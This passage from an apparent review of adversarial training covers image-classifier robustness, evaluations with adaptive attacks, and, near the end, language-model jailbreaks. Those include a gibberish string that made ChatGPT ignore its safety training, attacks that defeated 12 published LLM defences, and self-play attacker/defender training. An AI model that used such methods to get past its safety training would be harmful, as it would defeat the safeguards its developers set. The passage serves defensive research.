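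Mądry and colleagues gave evidence that multi-step attacks come close to the maximum loss. They attacked the same image from 100,000 random starting points and ended at many different altered images, all with very similar losses. They conjectured that no gradient-based attack would do much better. Their evidence can't rule out a rare change to the image that raises the loss much more but that gradient-based attacks would miss.

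In principle, a program can prove that no permitted change alters the label, which is called certification. Exact certification of neural networks is NP-complete, and Rios Insua and colleagues describe exact solution of the inner problem as intractable for moderate to large networks. Approximate methods exist, but some need so many noisy copies of each image that researchers typically test them on only 1% of the standard validation images. Mangal and colleagues write that certified defences are not widely adopted, and that accuracy against the best available attack is only an upper limit on a network's true robustness.

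### Accuracy on ordinary inputs

Preparing a classifier for the worst case lowers its accuracy when no one attacks. Mądry and colleagues' ordinary network would mislabel about 48 of 1,000 unaltered photographs, and their adversarially trained one about 127. Samsinger and colleagues calculated how common attacks must be to justify this loss, and found a similar loss for other defences. One lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 95.6% to 90.0%, and another from 88% to 80%.

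Brückner and Scheffer criticized worst-case spam filters for the same reason. The objection may be stronger against adversarial training, since their worst-case filter beat an ordinary one on later email in most test periods.

Mangal and colleagues argue that the loss of accuracy isn't inevitable. If images of different classes are always further apart than the attacker can move them, some classifier is both accurate and robust. But training may not find it, and in Kang and colleagues' experiments accuracy on unaltered images fell steadily as the limit on the attacker's changes grew.

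### Alternating updates may not converge

Adversarial training alternates between attacking the network and updating it. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2022) proved in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* that this process can fail to converge, even for a linear classifier.

In their model, each feature has an average value of μ in one class and −μ in the other. A feature is "non-robust" if the attacker's limit ε is at least as large as the size of μ. Take a feature with μ = 0.01 and a limit of ε = 0.02:

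1. The classifier gives the feature a positive weight, because positive values indicate the first class.
2. The attacker shifts the first class down by 0.02, so its average becomes −0.01. The second class moves the opposite way.
3. The defender retrains on the shifted data, where negative values now indicate the first class, and the weight becomes negative.
4. The attacker reverses direction. The average of the first class becomes 0.03, and retraining makes the weight positive again.

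The weight keeps changing sign because each update fits the latest attack but is wrong for the next one. The spammer in Dalvi and colleagues' game similarly kept alternating between two sets of words.

The game has a Nash equilibrium, and its classifier is unique. At equilibrium, the attacker shifts the feature by only 0.01, which makes its average zero in both classes. The feature then carries no information, so the defender gives it a weight of zero, and the attacker gains nothing by shifting it further. The equilibrium classifier uses only features that the attacker can't reverse.

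Balcan and colleagues tested alternating training on artificial data with about 2,000 weak features and one strong feature that was right 70% of the time. It produced a classifier that was right on all unaltered data but had zero accuracy under attack. They also inserted the formula for the worst attack into the defender's objective and solved a single optimization problem, as Brückner and Scheffer had done in 2011. That classifier was right about 70% of the time, with or without an attack, but the method requires a formula for the worst attack, which neural networks don't have.

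The proof assumes that the defender retrains completely before each new attack. In practice, the defender makes one small adjustment per batch. When Balcan and colleagues trained linear classifiers to tell handwritten zeros from ones, the two methods had similar accuracy under attack as long as the defender made only one adjustment per round. With two adjustments, the accuracy of alternating training fell by about 10 percentage points, and with three by almost 20. Small adjustments may therefore partly explain why adversarial training works as well as it does. Mądry and colleagues also saw the loss on attacked images fall steadily during training. There is still no general guarantee that training converges, but their results suggest that it can work without one.

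### Larger models and the cost of training

Neural networks remove the restriction to linear models, and the min-max method needs the extra flexibility. A simple boundary may be enough to separate two sets of images, but one that also stays some distance from every image has to bend around them. When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks against a strong attacker, the networks gave every image the same label, although ordinary training of the same networks worked well. Larger networks could learn to resist the attack.

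Gradient attacks also replace the exact solutions that limited the early games. They need no formula for the attacker's response and no list of possible inputs, but they give the designer no proof that the result is the best response.

The extra computation comes mainly from the attack. Each attack step takes about as much work as an ordinary training update, so with seven attack steps per update, training takes about eight times as much computation. With the 40 steps that Mądry and colleagues used for handwritten digits, it takes about 41 times as much. The method of Robey and colleagues attacks once for each wrong class, so with ten classes and ten steps per attack, it needs 90 attack steps per update. The slowest Nash algorithm of Brückner and colleagues took up to 150 times as long as ordinary training. The multiple hasn't changed much since then, but the models are far larger.

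Researchers have found ways to reduce the training time that adversarial training requires. In *Adversarial Training for Free!*, Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues (2019) used each gradient calculation to update both the attack and the network. Their method reached similar robustness 7 to 30 times faster than other strong methods.

More computation has brought steady but limited progress. In 2017 the best network of Mądry and colleagues was right on about 46% of attacked CIFAR-10 images. By 2023 the best that Robey and colleagues tested was right on 70.7%, with the same limit of 8 and a stronger set of attacks. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues raised this to about 74% in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024). They estimated how accuracy grows with model size, data and computation, and predicted that it would level off near 90%. People also reached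 only about 90% on the attacked images, because the limit of 8, which designers chose to keep changes harmless, still allowed some that altered what the image showed.

*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* compares vision models trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images. Model size and careful data selection mattered more than the type of training, and some models trained on smaller, well-chosen datasets were more robust than others trained on far more images.

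### Testing with adaptive attacks

Dalvi and colleagues tested their filter only against the spammer it was designed for, not against one who knew the filter had been adjusted. Many designers of defences for neural networks made a similar mistake, which other researchers soon exposed.

The remedy is to test each defence with an adaptive attack, which is designed for that defence with full knowledge of how it works. Carlini and colleagues consider tests without such attacks to be of "very limited utility", because existing attacks were tuned to beat older defences. A common failure is gradient masking, where the defence stops gradient attacks by making the gradients useless, but the changes that fool the network still exist and the attacker can find them another way.

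Three evaluations show how often published claims failed:

| Evaluation | Defences examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* | 9, for image classifiers | 7 relied on masked gradients; the attacks defeated 6 of these completely and 1 partly |
| Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* | 13, of which 12 for image classifiers and 1 for speech recognition | The attacks got around all 13 |
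| Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), *The Attacker Moves Second* | 12, for language models | The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them |

Gilmer and colleagues counted 18 overturned defences by July 2018, including those in two other papers by Carlini and Wagner. The 2020 result is more worrying than the 2018 one because the designers of those 13 defences had tried to test them with adaptive attacks, but evidently hadn't tried hard enough to defeat them. In all three evaluations, researchers chose which defences to test, so the counts don't give a failure rate for defences in general.

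The adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues was one of the two defences in the 2018 evaluation that did not rely on masked gradients. Later attacks have lowered its measured accuracy only slightly. In Robey and colleagues' tests, the accuracy of a network with standard adversarial training fell from 46.7% under a ten-step attack to 44.4% under the attack with self-adjusting steps. But adversarial training can also produce masked gradients, as it did when Tramèr and Boneh trained a network on handwritten digits against three kinds of attack. The network seemed to resist all three, but it was right only about half the time against attacks that didn't use gradients.

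Adaptive testing answers part of the circularity objection to the early games, because the attacker now responds to the finished defence and can be someone other than its designer. Mądry and colleagues, for example, published their code and invited others to attack their network. But Carlini and colleagues also ask attackers to stay within the limit that the defence states. Attacks outside that limit may be useful research but don't count as breaking the defence. The designer therefore still chooses the attacker's options, and a network can pass every adaptive test without being safe from someone who ignores the limit.

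### What a limit means for text

A small change to a pixel is easy to define, but text has no obvious equivalent. Early work on text counted changed words, which is a poor measure of whether the meaning is preserved. Vorobeychik describes a later approach that represents each word as a list of numbers, so that words with similar meanings lie close together, and limits the distance between a word and its replacement. This handles single words better but doesn't capture the meaning of whole sentences, so researchers have proposed more complex cost functions.

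Even a good measure of similarity would be irrelevant for chatbots. Someone who wants a language model to give an answer that its developer trained it to refuse can use any prompt that produces the answer, and has no need to stay close to an innocent one. The prompt doesn't even have to be readable. Mangal and colleagues give the example of a string of gibberish that made ChatGPT ignore its safety training. In Gilmer and colleagues' terms, this attacker faces at most a constraint on content, like a spammer whose email must still sell something.

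Only the attacker's effort remains in the cost function, such as the number of attempts and the computing time. Nasr and colleagues showed that a defence's measured success depends heavily on this effort. They defeated 12 defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in the original evaluations. Their attackers put in more effort, with methods that included automated search, reinforcement learning and people working by hand. A defence that holds against a fixed list of known prompts may fail against an attacker who keeps trying.

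### Training attacker and defender models together

If no formula describes the possible attacks, a language model can write them. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), one model writes prompts meant to draw out harmful answers, then responds to them as the defender. Another model judges each exchange, and its verdict serves as the reward for both roles. The attacker and defender improve together, so the attacker doesn't specialize in beating an outdated defender.

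When the attacker and defender were trained together, the attacker produced more varied prompts than one trained against a fixed defender, and the defender resisted attacks better than one trained against a fixed attacker. The paper treats the game as zero-sum and proves that at a Nash equilibrium the defender would give safe responses to any prompt.

This setup changes the old assumptions without eliminating them. The judge now supplies the payoff function, so if it wrongly rates a harmful answer as safe, training neither penalizes the defender for giving that answer nor rewards the attacker for eliciting it. The range of attacks depends on what the attacking model can generate instead of on an explicit limit. The proof applies only at equilibrium, and Balcan and colleagues' linear classifier example shows that alternating training can fail to reach one even in a much simpler game.

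### Which objections remain

| Objection to the early games | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The payoff function may be wrong | Removed for images, changed for language models | The attacker's gain is the network's loss; for language models, a judge decides what counts as a gain |
| The cost function may be wrong | Still in force | A norm limit makes small changes free and all others impossible, and many real attackers ignore it |
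| Attackers may not respond optimally | Removed, on one condition | A worst-case guarantee covers weaker attacks, but only if training finds the worst change |
| Common knowledge is out of reach | Removed | The defender assumes a fully informed attacker and doesn't need to know the attacker's beliefs |
| The models are too simple | Removed | The method works with large neural networks and needs their flexibility |
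| The game is too hard to solve | Changed | Gradient attacks make training feasible at several times the usual cost, without a general guarantee of convergence |
| Designers test against their own attacker | Changed | Adaptive attacks target the finished defence but usually stay within the designer's limit |
| Preparing for attacks harms ordinary performance | Still in force | On CIFAR-10, accuracy on unaltered images fell from 95.2% to 87.3% |
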